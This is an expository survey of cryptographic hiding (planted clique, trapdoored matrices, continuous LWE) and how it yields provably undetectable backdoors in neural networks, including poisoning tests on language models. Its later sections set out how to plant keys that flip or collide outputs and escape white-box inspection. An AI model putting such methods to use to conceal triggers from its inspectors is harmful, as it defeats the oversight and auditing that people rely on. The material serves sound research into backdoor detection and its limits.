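In a permuted puzzle, someone draws many strings of symbols from one of two sources and shuffles the symbols in every string in the same secret way. The solver has to identify the source. In 2019, Elette Boyle, Justin Holmgren and Mor Weiss constructed puzzles that are easy without the shuffle but as hard with it as a standard problem related to discrete logarithms. A shuffle alone can therefore make a pattern hard to detect, at least for specially designed sources.

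The puzzles that motivated their work are less well understood. In 2017, two teams proposed that certain sets of points with a hidden algebraic pattern look random after a secret shuffle of the whole space. They wanted to use this to search a database without revealing to its owner which record they wanted. One team also published a simpler "toy" version of the conjecture to encourage others to study it. Boyle, Holmgren and Weiss proved that the toy version resists every attack that uses only averages over the samples. But *A Note on the Permuted Puzzles Toy Conjecture* (Blackwell and Wootters, 2021) refutes the toy version with a different kind of attack, which does not refute the full conjecture. Another team independently refuted the toy version too.

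Whether a scramble works can depend on small details. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) relies on the assumption that noisy codewords look random after a secret shuffle of their positions and a secret renaming of their symbols. The paper also proves that the assumption is false without the renaming.

### Matrices that only look random

Multiplying an *n* × *n* matrix by a vector normally takes about *n*² steps. In February 2025, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir introduced trapdoored matrices, which look random to every efficient test but allow much faster multiplication for someone with the key. Braverman and Newman independently had the same idea in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (2025). They wanted to let a weak computer hand large calculations to a server without revealing its data.

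Both teams build such a matrix as *M* = *AB* + *E*. When the entries are 0s and 1s, *A* is tall and narrow, *B* is short and wide, and *E* is mostly zeros. Suppose *M* has a million rows and a million columns, *A* has 1,000 columns, *B* has 1,000 rows, and 5% of the entries of *E* are 1. Multiplying a vector by *M* directly takes a trillion steps. Someone with the key can multiply the vector by *B* and then by *A*, and add the product of *E* and the vector, which takes about 52 billion steps. Using trapdoored matrices for *A* and *B* as well reduces this further, to not much more than *n* steps for an *n*-by-*n* matrix.

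Without *E*, the matrix would be easy to recognise, because its rank would be at most 1,000. The noise also prevents even an attacker who already has *A* from finding *B*. Each column of *M* gives a million equations for the 1,000 unknown bits in the matching column of *B*, and any 1,000 independent equations would determine those bits if they were all correct. But if 5% of the equations are wrong, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen ones are all correct is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Faster attacks exist, but under the learning parity with noise assumption, none of them is efficient. The noise must not be too rare, though. Braverman and Newman point out that this simple method works once the expected number of errors among the 1,000 chosen equations falls to about one.

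This construction doesn't work for the real numbers that neural networks calculate with, so Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proposed another one, which hides a simple rotation. They repeatedly pick two of *n* coordinates at random and rotate them by a random angle. After about *n*² log *n* steps, the combined rotation is practically random. They conjecture that far fewer steps, about *n* times a power of log *n*, are enough to prevent any efficient test from distinguishing it from a random rotation. Someone who knows the steps can apply or undo the rotation quickly.

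The evidence for this conjecture is growing but partial. In *On the Pseudo-Mixing of Kac's Walk*, Pillai, Smith and Vaikuntanathan (2026) proved it for tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the matrix entries. They note that proving it for all efficient tests would prove that P and NP differ. In *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*, Braverman, Jain and Newman (2026) studied a similar construction for finite number systems, in which each step adds a multiple of one row to another. They proved that any small set of entries chosen in advance soon looks random, which rules out tests that read only those entries. But the toy puzzle had comparable support before it was broken, and Braverman and colleagues warn that added structure has often led to attacks in this field.

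If the conjecture is right, a layer's weights could look random and still have a much shorter description that nobody can find. This would not mean the layer hides the algorithm it runs, because a network that stores *M* as an ordinary weight matrix does all *n*² multiplications instead of using the shortcut. If it used the shortcut, its weights would contain the simple steps, and the inspector could read them.

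*Trapdoored Matrices* (Yu and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, records a much more pessimistic view of interpretability. According to the notes, safety research on model internals seems likely to be "a dead end", because an adversary has too many ways to communicate secretly with a model. Trapdoored matrices are weak evidence for this, because what they hide is a shortcut that the network doesn't use.

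### Why networks are easier to unscramble

The secure scrambles are protected in different ways. The matrix *AB* + *E* relies on its noise, *E*. McEliece's public matrix contains no noise, because the sender adds errors only to the messages. Its structure stays hidden only while nobody can guess the original code or find an efficient test that still works after the scramble.

A network with secretly rotated activations usually has none of these protections. Its weights are exact apart from rounding, and the inspector can collect as many activations as they want. Its features are unlikely to follow bell curves. The original model or a closely related one is often public, and even if neither is, the inspector usually knows what the input and output tokens mean.

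A trainer could try to make up for this by adding noise to the hidden values. The network would have to tolerate the noise or remove it before using the values. In McEliece's system, the receiver removes the errors with a private key that never leaves their computer. A network that removed noise this way would have to store the key in its weights, like the exponent *d* in the cube-root example.

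## How well can a planted pattern hide in random data?

McEliece's public matrix and the trapdoored matrix *AB* + *E* both look random but contain a structure that someone put there. Computer scientists call this a planted structure. The most studied example is a group of people who all know each other, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances.

### A clique among 10,000 people

If we toss a coin for each pair among 10,000 people to decide whether they know each other, we get a random graph, in which the people are vertices and each acquaintance is an edge. A clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else.

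Some cliques arise by chance. A group of *k* people contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so it is a clique with probability 2 to the power −*k*(*k* − 1)/2. Multiplying this by the number of groups of size *k* gives the expected number of cliques of that size, which is about 12 for *k* = 21 and 0.0025 for *k* = 22. The largest clique that arises by chance therefore almost certainly has 21 members.

In the planted clique problem, someone picks *k* people at random from a group of *n* and introduces them all to each other. If *n* is 10,000 and *k* is 50, a computer with unlimited time could find the planted clique, because no natural clique comes close to that size. But the known fast methods need *k* to be of order √*n*, which is 100 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) describes the range between the largest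 natural clique and √*n* as widely conjectured to be intractable. This range widens as the group grows. With a million people, the largest natural clique has 33 members, while √*n* is 1,000.

A greedy search starts with one person and keeps adding anyone who knows everybody chosen so far. According to *How to hide a clique?* (2020), it finds a clique of about log *n* members. In this example, that is about 13 people, fewer than in the largest natural clique.

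### How the spectral method works

Counting acquaintances reveals only very large cliques. An ordinary person in this graph knows about 5,000 others, with a standard deviation of 50. Joining a clique of 800 adds about 400 acquaintances, which stands out, but joining one of 150 adds only 75, and hundreds of ordinary people have that many extra by chance.

The spectral method combines weak evidence from the whole graph. It represents the graph as a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with 1 for each pair who know each other and −1 for each pair who don't. The largest eigenvalue measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector. For a purely random graph, it is about 2√*n*, or 200. A planted clique of *k* people adds a block of 1s, which by itself would stretch a vector by a factor of *k*. Random matrix theory shows that once *k* exceeds √*n*, the largest eigenvalue rises to about *k* + *n*/*k*. For *k*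 = 150 this is 217, so the clique is detectable. For *k* = 100 it is 200, the same as without a clique.

The matching eigenvector can also be used to identify the clique's members. For *k* = 150, their entries are about nine times the typical size of the others. One can take the 150 people with the largest entries, then correct any mistakes by keeping everyone who knows most of that group.

Other methods lower the constant in front of √*n*. Kunisky and Mao credit Deshpande and Montanari with a fast algorithm that works down to *k* = 0.61√*n*, and Kunisky and Mao's own algorithm works down to 0.33√*n*. These constants apply to very large graphs. No known polynomial-time method works when *k* grows more slowly than √*n*.

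### A slow search that always works

A searcher who can't find the clique directly can guess a few of its members. Each correct guess lets the searcher discard everyone the guessed member doesn't know, which removes about half of the remaining outsiders and none of the clique.

For a planted clique of 50 among 10,000 people, three correct guesses leave the other 47 members among about 1,300 people. The spectral method now works, because 47 is larger than the square root of 1,300, which is about 36. Three people picked at random all belong to the clique about once in 8.5 million tries. A modern computer can manage that many, so a clique of this size isn't really safe.

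The same clique of 50 is much harder to find among a million people. The searcher needs about ten correct guesses, which takes around 3 × 10⁴³ random tries. In general, the number of correct guesses needed grows with log *n*, and each one multiplies the work by at most *n*. The search therefore runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning *n* to a power proportional to log *n*. It finds any planted clique that is clearly larger than the natural ones.

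This makes planted clique weaker than the problems cryptographers prefer, for which the attacker's work should grow almost exponentially with problem size. The million-person graph takes 500 billion bits to write down, while a public key of a few thousand bits can offer similar protection.

### Detecting a pattern without finding it

Detection means deciding whether a graph contains a planted clique, and recovery means identifying its members. Anyone who can recover the clique can also detect it. But some tests can detect other planted structures, such as scrambled Goppa codes, without recovering the key.

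*Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) proves that most versions of the planted clique hardness conjecture are equivalent. These include versions about detecting the clique or recovering it, and versions that require the algorithm to succeed almost always or only occasionally.

Counting edges still detects a planted clique slightly better than chance, because the clique adds edges. A clique of 50 adds about 610 edges to the 10,000-person graph, while the total varies by about 3,500 from one random graph to the next. Guessing "planted" whenever the total is above average gives a distinguishing advantage of about 0.07. In larger graphs the advantage shrinks roughly as *k*²/*n*. Cryptographers usually require it to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*, so planted clique can't provide the strongest form of hiding.

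### Why researchers think the gap is real

Nobody has proved that small planted cliques are hard to find, even assuming that P and NP differ. The evidence that they are hard to find comes from proofs that particular families of algorithms fail to find them.

A statistical-query algorithm uses averages over the data instead of individual data points. For each function it chooses, it receives the function's average value with a small error. Gradient descent is similar because it adjusts weights using averages over examples.

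Suppose each person's list of acquaintances is one data point. Only *k* of the *n* lists belong to clique members, so the clique can shift the share of lists with any given property by at most *k*/*n*. A sample of *n* lists gives that share only to within about 1/√*n*, which is larger than *k*/*n* when *k* is below √*n*. The error is smaller for rare properties. Only two or three outsiders typically know all of 12 given people, so if those 12 belong to a clique of 50, the other 38 members stand out. But the algorithm would first have to guess 12 members, which requires the same slow search as before. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014), which uses planted clique as a hardness assumption, cites a proof that such algorithms cannot recover cliques of smaller order than √*n*.

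**Sums of squares.** This method searches for a proof that a graph has no clique of size *k*. It assigns each person a variable *x*ᵢ, equal to 1 for clique members and 0 for others, and writes the rules for a clique as equations, such as *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ = 0 when persons *i* and *j* don't know each other. It then looks for a way to combine these equations that would make a sum of squares negative, which is impossible. The polynomials in the proof may have degree at most *d*, and the search takes roughly *n* raised to a power proportional to *d* steps.

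The spectral method gives a simple proof of this kind. A clique of size *k* forces the largest eigenvalue to be at least *k* − 1, so a random graph with a largest eigenvalue of 200 can't contain a clique of more than 201 members. The true maximum is 21, and proofs of higher degree don't close the gap by much. According to Kunisky and Mao, the best result shows that proofs of degree *d* fail to rule out a clique of size *k* when *k* is at most *n* to the power 1/2 − *c*√(*d*/log *n*), for some constant *c*. For any fixed *d*, this exponent approaches 1/2 as *n* grows, but the result doesn't cover every clique smaller than √*n*.

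A **low-degree polynomial** test computes a polynomial in the matrix entries, such as the number of edges (degree 1) or triangles (degree 3). Its low-degree advantage is the polynomial's average value with the planted pattern minus its average value without it, divided by its standard deviation without the pattern.

One can calculate the best possible value for planted clique. In a random graph, the product of any set of different entries averages 0. With a planted clique, it averages the probability that all the people involved are in the clique, which is about (*k*/*n*)^*v* for *v* people. The square of the best advantage is the sum of the squares of these averages. Since there are about *n*^*v*/*v*! ways to choose *v* people, a pattern that can connect them in *N* ways contributes about

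(*k*²/*n*)^*v* × *N*/*v*!

When *k* is much smaller than √*n*, these terms shrink quickly as *v* grows, and the sum stays small for polynomials of degree around log *n*. For tree-shaped patterns, *N* is *v*^(*v* − 2), so *N*/*v*! grows roughly like e^*v*. The terms start to increase when e*k*²/*n* exceeds 1, which means *k* exceeds 0.61√*n*. Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm achieves this constant. Kunisky and Mao reach 0.33√*n* by counting more complicated patterns than trees.

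In his 2018 thesis, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if polynomials of degree slightly above log *n* have only a bounded advantage, then no polynomial-time test can reliably detect the pattern. The two main conditions are that the pattern does not depend on how the vertices are numbered, and that the test still works after random values replace a small share of the entries.

### Where these predictions have failed

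Hopkins included noise because exact methods can find some patterns when there is no noise. All three families of algorithms fail on systems of linear equations modulo 2, but Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools for simultaneous equations, solves them quickly. It fails if even a few of the equations are wrong.

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, found a less obvious example. Each sample is a vector of *d* numbers that looks Gaussian (follows a bell curve) in every direction except a secret one, *u*, along which its coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Sum-of-squares and low-degree bounds suggested that efficient algorithms needed about *d*² samples to find *u*, but their lattice-based method needs only *d* + 1. For *d* = 100, that is 101 samples instead of about 10,000.

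The method uses the fact that *d* + 1 vectors in *d* dimensions always satisfy a linear relation, so some weighted sum of the samples is zero. Anyone can compute the weights λᵢ from the samples. Taking the coordinate of this sum along *u* gives λ₁*x*₁ + … + λ_(*d*+1)*x*_(*d*+1) = 0, where every *x*ᵢ is an unknown +1 or −1. If the weights have enough digits, essentially only the right signs satisfy this equation. The LLL algorithm, which finds short vectors in lattices, can recover the signs, and solving ordinary linear equations then gives *u*.

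Even slight noise along *u* defeats the trick. For large *d*, rounding the numbers to 16 bits, as engineers often do with network weights, would add too much noise. But Zadik and colleagues point out that planted clique is also noiseless in this sense, since replacing even a small share of the edges at random would destroy the clique. Hopkins's conjecture therefore supports the claim that a related problem is hard, in which the planted group is unusually well connected but not perfectly so. Zadik and colleagues know of no way to find cliques with LLL.

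A strong form of the conjecture is false even with noise. This form predicts longer running times when polynomials of higher degree fail. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues refuted it in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) by hiding the values of a polynomial over a finite field in a graph and shuffling the vertices. Any small set of edges in this graph is perfectly random, so low-degree tests have no advantage, and the conjecture predicts that detection takes nearly exponential time. But an algorithm from coding theory, which can recover a polynomial even when most of its values are wrong, detects the hidden polynomial in quasi-polynomial time and tolerates noise.

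In July 2026, Mao disproved the conjecture for polynomial time, which had remained open, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. Mao's test picks a few reference vertices and lists each other vertex's connections to them as 0s and 1s. It then extends each list with products of its entries. The extended lists are linearly independent in a random graph but not in the planted graph, because the planted graph's entries come from polynomials whose products still have fairly low degree. Similar products expose a scrambled Reed–Solomon code. Mao arrived at the final construction through several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6.

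These two examples are elaborate constructions, but *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, March 2026) gives a simpler one, in which a small fraction of the data points lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In the simplest version, with 10,000 dimensions, 1% of the points could be at the origin and the rest spread out. About nine of every 900 samples would then be at the origin, and a program can detect the pattern by looking for them, even if their positions are slightly off. Low-degree polynomials can't reliably detect it, because they are poor at measuring how many points crowd into a tiny region. The random data don't have independent coordinates, so the example falls outside Hopkins's original conditions.

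None of these algorithms finds small planted cliques. Buhai and colleagues still regard the failure of low-degree tests as possible evidence that a problem is hard. But this evidence concerns a large class of familiar methods, and an inspector might know an algebraic method outside it.

### Bad assets in a financial product

Planted patterns could also help a seller of financial derivatives. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge considered a bank that bundles assets such as mortgages into derivatives. Unlike the buyers, the bank knows which assets are bad.

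Suppose each derivative contains 100 assets and pays out unless more than 60 of them fail. Each good asset independently has a 50% chance of failing, so a derivative with only good assets fails about 2% of the time. With 10 bad assets that are certain to fail, the risk rises to 12%, and with 20 it rises to about 46%. The bank can therefore do a lot of damage by concentrating its bad assets in a few derivatives.

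A bank that knows which assets are bad can plant a pattern by concentrating them in a few rigged derivatives. If the derivatives are drawn on one side of a page and the assets on the other, with a line from each derivative to every asset it contains, there are unusually many lines between the rigged derivatives and the bad assets. A buyer can see every line but doesn't know which assets are bad, and checking every combination would take too long. Arora and colleagues showed that if such dense patches are hard to detect, buyers with limited computing power can't distinguish rigged derivatives from honestly assembled ones. Derivatives could then make the bank's private knowledge more costly to buyers, although economists usually expect them to reduce that cost.

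The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that any bank did this. It also assumes that the bank chooses which assets go where. Buyers could instead insist on a public random draw, which would protect them without their having to solve the hard problem.

### Patterns in a secret direction

Other planted patterns are hidden coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which data vary most. In sparse PCA, this direction involves only a few of the original coordinates. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines the detection problem as deciding whether *t* samples come from an ordinary Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions or from one with extra variance θ along a secret direction *v*, which has only *k* nonzero entries.

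One simple test measures the variance of each coordinate separately. If the *k* nonzero entries of *v* have equal size, each of the corresponding coordinates has extra variance θ/*k*. The largest random error among *d* measured variances is of order √(log *d*/*t*), so the test works once θ is larger than about *k*√(log *d*/*t*). Choudhary and colleagues use sparse PCA to hide backdoors in image classifiers. They assume that no efficient test succeeds when *k* is at most √*d* and θ is of smaller order than this threshold.

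With 10,000 dimensions, a million samples and *k* = 20, the threshold is an extra variance of about 6%, ignoring constant factors. A search through every set of 20 coordinates would need only about 1%, but there are far too many sets to try.

*Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) showed that this problem is hard if planted clique is hard. The two patterns are similar because, if each row of the graph's matrix is a sample, the columns of the clique members tend to vary together, like the coordinates in *v*. But a proof that relies only on planted clique can't establish more than quasi-polynomial hardness. Choudhary and colleagues' assumption also allows an efficient test to have a small advantage that approaches zero as *d* grows.

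Continuous learning with errors (CLWE) offers stronger hiding. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, define it using a secret direction *w* in *n* dimensions. Each sample consists of a random Gaussian vector *y* and the number

*z* = γ⟨*y*, *w*⟩ + noise, modulo 1.

Here ⟨*y*, *w*⟩ is the coordinate of *y* along *w*, γ sets the scale, and "modulo 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The task is to find *w*, or just to distinguish these samples from ones in which *z* is random.

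Among the samples with *z* close to 0, the vectors *y* form thin parallel layers perpendicular to *w*, which Bruna and colleagues call "Gaussian pancakes". For *n* = 100 and γ = 20, there are about eight layers per standard deviation. The data look Gaussian along almost every other direction. When they are projected onto a direction ten degrees from *w*, the layers overlap so much that the ripples in the density are smaller than one part in 10¹⁵. A random direction in 100 dimensions has less than one chance in 10⁷⁵ of being within ten degrees of *w*.

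Independent component analysis, which can undo a secret rotation, doesn't help in this example. Even along *w*, the average fourth power matches the bell curve's to more than 500 decimal places, so a step-by-step search has no slope to follow.

Someone who knows the key *w* can reveal the layers by computing one weighted sum per sample. Because the key is only 100 numbers and takes very little computation to use, this relabelling doesn't create the pattern.

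### From secret directions to lattices

There is also better evidence of hardness for CLWE than for planted clique, and it comes from lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a set of basis vectors. Finding a short vector in the lattice, or the lattice point closest to a given target, can be very hard when the basis is poorly chosen.

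Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least 2√*n* and the noise is not too small, an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of such problems on every lattice. This reduction from worst-case to average-case hardness means that if quantum computers can't efficiently solve those approximate problems on the hardest lattices, typical CLWE samples must be hard too.

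The main step of the proof turns a lattice problem into CLWE samples. Every lattice has a dual, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Suppose we have a target *t* = *u* + *w*, where *u* is the nearest point of the dual lattice and *w* is a small unknown offset. (In this step *w* can have any length, but finding it still amounts to finding a hidden direction.)

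1. Draw a random vector *y* from the original lattice.
2. Compute ⟨*y*, *t*⟩ modulo 1. Since ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ is a whole number, it disappears, and the result equals ⟨*y*, *w*⟩ modulo 1.
3. Add a little noise to both *y* and the result, and rescale *y*. This gives a CLWE sample whose secret is *w*, although we never knew *w*.
4. Use the supposed CLWE algorithm on many such samples to find *w*, and subtract it from *t* to get *u*.

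A quantum procedure can then use a method for finding nearest points to produce shorter random lattice vectors. Repeating the process shortens them further, until they are short enough to solve the original problem.

*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) removed the need for a quantum computer from this argument. It showed how to convert samples of learning with errors (LWE) directly into CLWE samples on an ordinary computer. LWE is the older problem behind much of lattice cryptography. It asks for a secret list of whole numbers, given many slightly wrong linear equations about it. For example, if the secret is (2, 5) and we calculate modulo 7, the equation with coefficients 3 and 1 has the correct answer 4, but the published answer might be 3 or 5. Earlier work had already linked LWE to worst-case lattice problems without quantum computation.

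Researchers believe that solving LWE takes nearly exponential time. If they are right, Gupte and colleagues' result implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the density of every mixture of slightly more than log *n* Gaussian clusters in *n* dimensions. This holds even though such a mixture has a short description and a polynomial number of samples contains enough information to estimate its density.

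This protection depends on the noise. If the layers have no thickness, LLL finds the secret direction in polynomial time, and Zadik and colleagues' version needs only *n* + 1 samples. The lattice argument applies when the noise shrinks only as a fixed power of *n*. It can also use lattices without the extra algebraic structure that the 2026 quantum attack exploits.

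## Can such patterns be hidden in a network's weights?

Continuous learning with errors (CLWE) and sparse PCA hide a direction in a list of random-looking vectors. Some neural networks contain such lists because their engineers fill the first layer with random numbers and train only the later layers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this to construct networks with a secret weakness that no efficient algorithm can detect, as long as certain lattice problems are hard.

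A bank might pay an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company could deliver an accurate network but keep a key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the network approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants, so the bank would like to know whether its network has such a backdoor.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

The definition compares two training procedures: an honest one that produces an ordinary network, and a dishonest one that produces a network together with a key. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the network gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of network apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, meaning an advantage that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the problem size *n* grows.

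Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only run the network on chosen inputs, while white-box undetectability also covers tests with access to all the weights.

If one-way functions exist, any network can have a backdoor that is undetectable in the black-box sense. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored network contains a signature checker next to the original network. When part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker sets the output. Nobody without the private key can efficiently produce such an input, so in every black-box test the network behaves like the original.

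An inspector with the weights can find the checker and understand what it does, but can't find an input that activates it.

### A secret direction that reverses every answer

Goldwasser and colleagues' main white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has a random vector *g* and a random offset *b*, and computes cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*)) for an input *x*. The entries of *g* are drawn from a bell curve and stay fixed during training. Training sets only each neuron's weight in the final sum, and the network outputs yes if that sum is positive.

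In the backdoored version, the vectors *g* come from the "Gaussian pancakes" of CLWE, whose layers are placed so that ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half for every neuron, where *s* is the secret key vector. Adding *s* to an input therefore shifts the angle inside each cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, and after a further 3.5 turns, cos(2π × 3.6) is −0.81. Every neuron's output changes sign, so their sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer unless the original sum was extremely close to zero.

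The key can have few nonzero entries. If inputs consist of 10,000 numbers, one version of the construction changes only 100 of them.

### The proof by reduction

To prove that no efficient inspector can detect this backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any successful detector into an algorithm for CLWE:

1. Suppose someone has a detector that flags backdoored networks more often than honest ones.
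2. Take a list of vectors that come either from an ordinary Gaussian distribution or from the pancakes, without knowing which.
3. Use them as the first layer of a new network and train the output weights as usual. This step doesn't require the key.
4. If the vectors were Gaussian, the result is an honest network. If they came from the pancakes, it is a backdoored one.
5. Run the detector on the network. Its answer distinguishes the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage as it has on networks.

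So if the lattice problems behind CLWE are hard even for quantum computers, the detector can't exist. This rules out every efficient method of inspection, including any not yet invented, even if the inspector has the training data.

The reduction works because the honest and dishonest training procedures differ only in how they draw the first layer. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demanded proof that the trainer followed the procedure would still be at risk unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

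Engineers usually train the first layer as well. Training it afterwards would not make the backdoored network easier to detect, because an inspector could apply the same training to either kind of network in step 3. But the key might stop working, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors survive further training.

They also describe a version for ReLU units, which relies on sparse PCA. The key is a direction along which the weights vary slightly more than they should. Adding a multiple of the key to an input raises the average output of the neurons, which can change a no into a yes but not the reverse. The protection is weaker than with lattices because the detector's advantage need not be negligible, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

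### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor can still be of little use to its owner if other people can learn to use it. In the cosine network, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to get *s*, then use it to alter any other input. The signature construction avoids this problem, because seeing valid signatures on some messages doesn't help anyone sign new ones.

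Another, more basic weakness is that people without the key can efficiently outperform someone who uses it, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. This is probably because the key is a long vector. The entries of *g* have a standard deviation of 1, so a step of length 1 in any direction typically moves the angle inside each cosine by about a full turn, enough to scramble the neurons' outputs. The key with 100 nonzero entries has length 20. If this is the reason, a much smaller random change would often alter the answer too.

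Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if some honest training procedure always produced networks that small input changes couldn't fool, an undetectable backdoor would give a network that looks just as robust, even though some small change to any input would fool it. No efficient test of the weights could then certify robustness. The argument is sound, but the cosine network is a poor example if honest versions are also easy to fool.

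### Hiding a key from an inspector with unlimited time

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, describes a key meant to let only its owner create collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that give nearly the same output. The owner of the key *z* can change any input *x* to *x* + *z*, and the output hardly changes. Collisions could matter in a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers so that other software can judge whether two images are similar.

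The strength of the backdoor is the ratio of two output differences. The numerator is the smallest difference that an efficient adversary without the key can achieve between the outputs of any two distinct inputs. The denominator is the largest difference between the outputs of an input *x* and its partner *x* + *z*. A strength above 1 means that the key produces closer collisions than any efficient adversary can find without it.

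The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the *n* input numbers by an *m* × *n* matrix *A* of random Gaussian entries, where *m* is much smaller than *n*, and training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch distances by very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

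The first layer has fewer outputs than inputs, so it must map some distinct inputs to nearby outputs. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could use linear algebra to find two with exactly the same output. Restricting inputs to whole numbers turns the search into a hard problem related to lattices. The constraint on the later layers rules out an easier way to find a collision there. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture on the result, Vafa (2026) notes that the theorem sets no fixed limit on depth.

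**How strong a key can be.** Suppose every entry of *z* is +1 or −1. Each of the *m* entries of *Az* then follows a bell curve with standard deviation √*n*. For small κ, the chance that one entry is within κ√*n* of zero is about 0.8κ, so the chance that all of them are is about (0.8κ)^*m*. There are 2^*n* choices of *z*, so the expected number of keys this strong is about 2^*n* × (0.8κ)^*m*. This number stays above 1 until κ falls to roughly 2^(−*n*/*m*).

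With 10,000 inputs and *m* = 100, this is 2^(−100), or about 10⁻³⁰. An ordinary random matrix therefore already has keys that good, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The best known polynomial-time method reaches a κ of about √(*m*/*n*), which is 0.1 in this example. A dishonest trainer can avoid the search by choosing *z* first and then drawing the matrix at random from those that make *Az* tiny.

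**Why the two versions look the same.** The distributions of planted and ordinary matrices differ only because choosing the key first slightly favours matrices with many good keys. Relative to a matrix with 10 good keys, one with 11 is 10% more likely to come up among planted matrices than among ordinary ones.

Most of the proof shows that this number varies little from one matrix to another. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the two kinds of network, which is the largest advantage any test can have, however long it runs. The bound is of order √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor.

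An inspector with unlimited time could try all 2^*n* candidates and find a key. The same search would also find one in an honest network, so finding a key doesn't show that anyone planted it. This part of the theorem relies on no unproven assumption. Only the claim that efficient adversaries can't find comparable collisions assumes that lattice problems are hard.

A simple test shows that the bound is nearly the best possible. Forcing *Az* to be almost zero lowers the expected sum of the squares of the entries of *A* by about *m*. In the example, the expected sum falls from 1,000,000 to 999,900, while the sum varies by about 1,400 from one random matrix to the next. A test based on this sum has an advantage of about 0.03, which is small but shrinks too slowly to be negligible. The CLWE construction gives efficient inspectors only a negligible advantage, but it doesn't protect against inspectors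 with unlimited time.

### How large the network has to be

Ignoring constants and minor factors, the guaranteed strength is

2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. In the example, 2^(*n*/*m*) is about 10³⁰ and √(*nm*) is 1,000, so the strength is about 10²⁷ divided by β. Depth can make β large. With the usual setting for leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01, each layer can contribute a factor of 100. Ten layers could then reduce the guarantee from 10²⁷ to 10⁷, which would still be a large advantage for the owner of the key.

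Milder compression gives no useful guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a network for pictures of clothes, whose first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For this network, 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8, while √(*nm*) is about 450, so the formula gives a strength below 1. The limit on detection is also weak, because √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues present the network as a proof of concept and leave exact estimates for particular sizes to future work.

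They also tested how hard it is to find collisions without the key, using matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The planted key gave *Az* a length of a few times 10⁻¹⁰, while three other methods got no lower than 0.03. An ordinary matrix of this size almost certainly has no key nearly as good, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise the matrices with planted keys. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient inspectors could not, but they haven't proved it.

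### Secrets that arrive through training data

In all these white-box constructions, the trainer controls the random numbers in the first layer. Someone who can only tamper with the training data is in a much weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a secret rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor and affects the network only through its training labels.

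If ordinary training on these examples produces a network that follows the rule, then training is an efficient way to learn the rule. An inspector with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy. A cryptographically hidden rule would have to be too hard to learn, so ordinary training can't put one in the network.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. In one, the key was a single position in the input, and the attacker's success rose together with the inspector's ability to reconstruct the rule. In the other, which was based on learning with rounding, a relative of learning with errors, both the attacker and the inspector did no better than chance.

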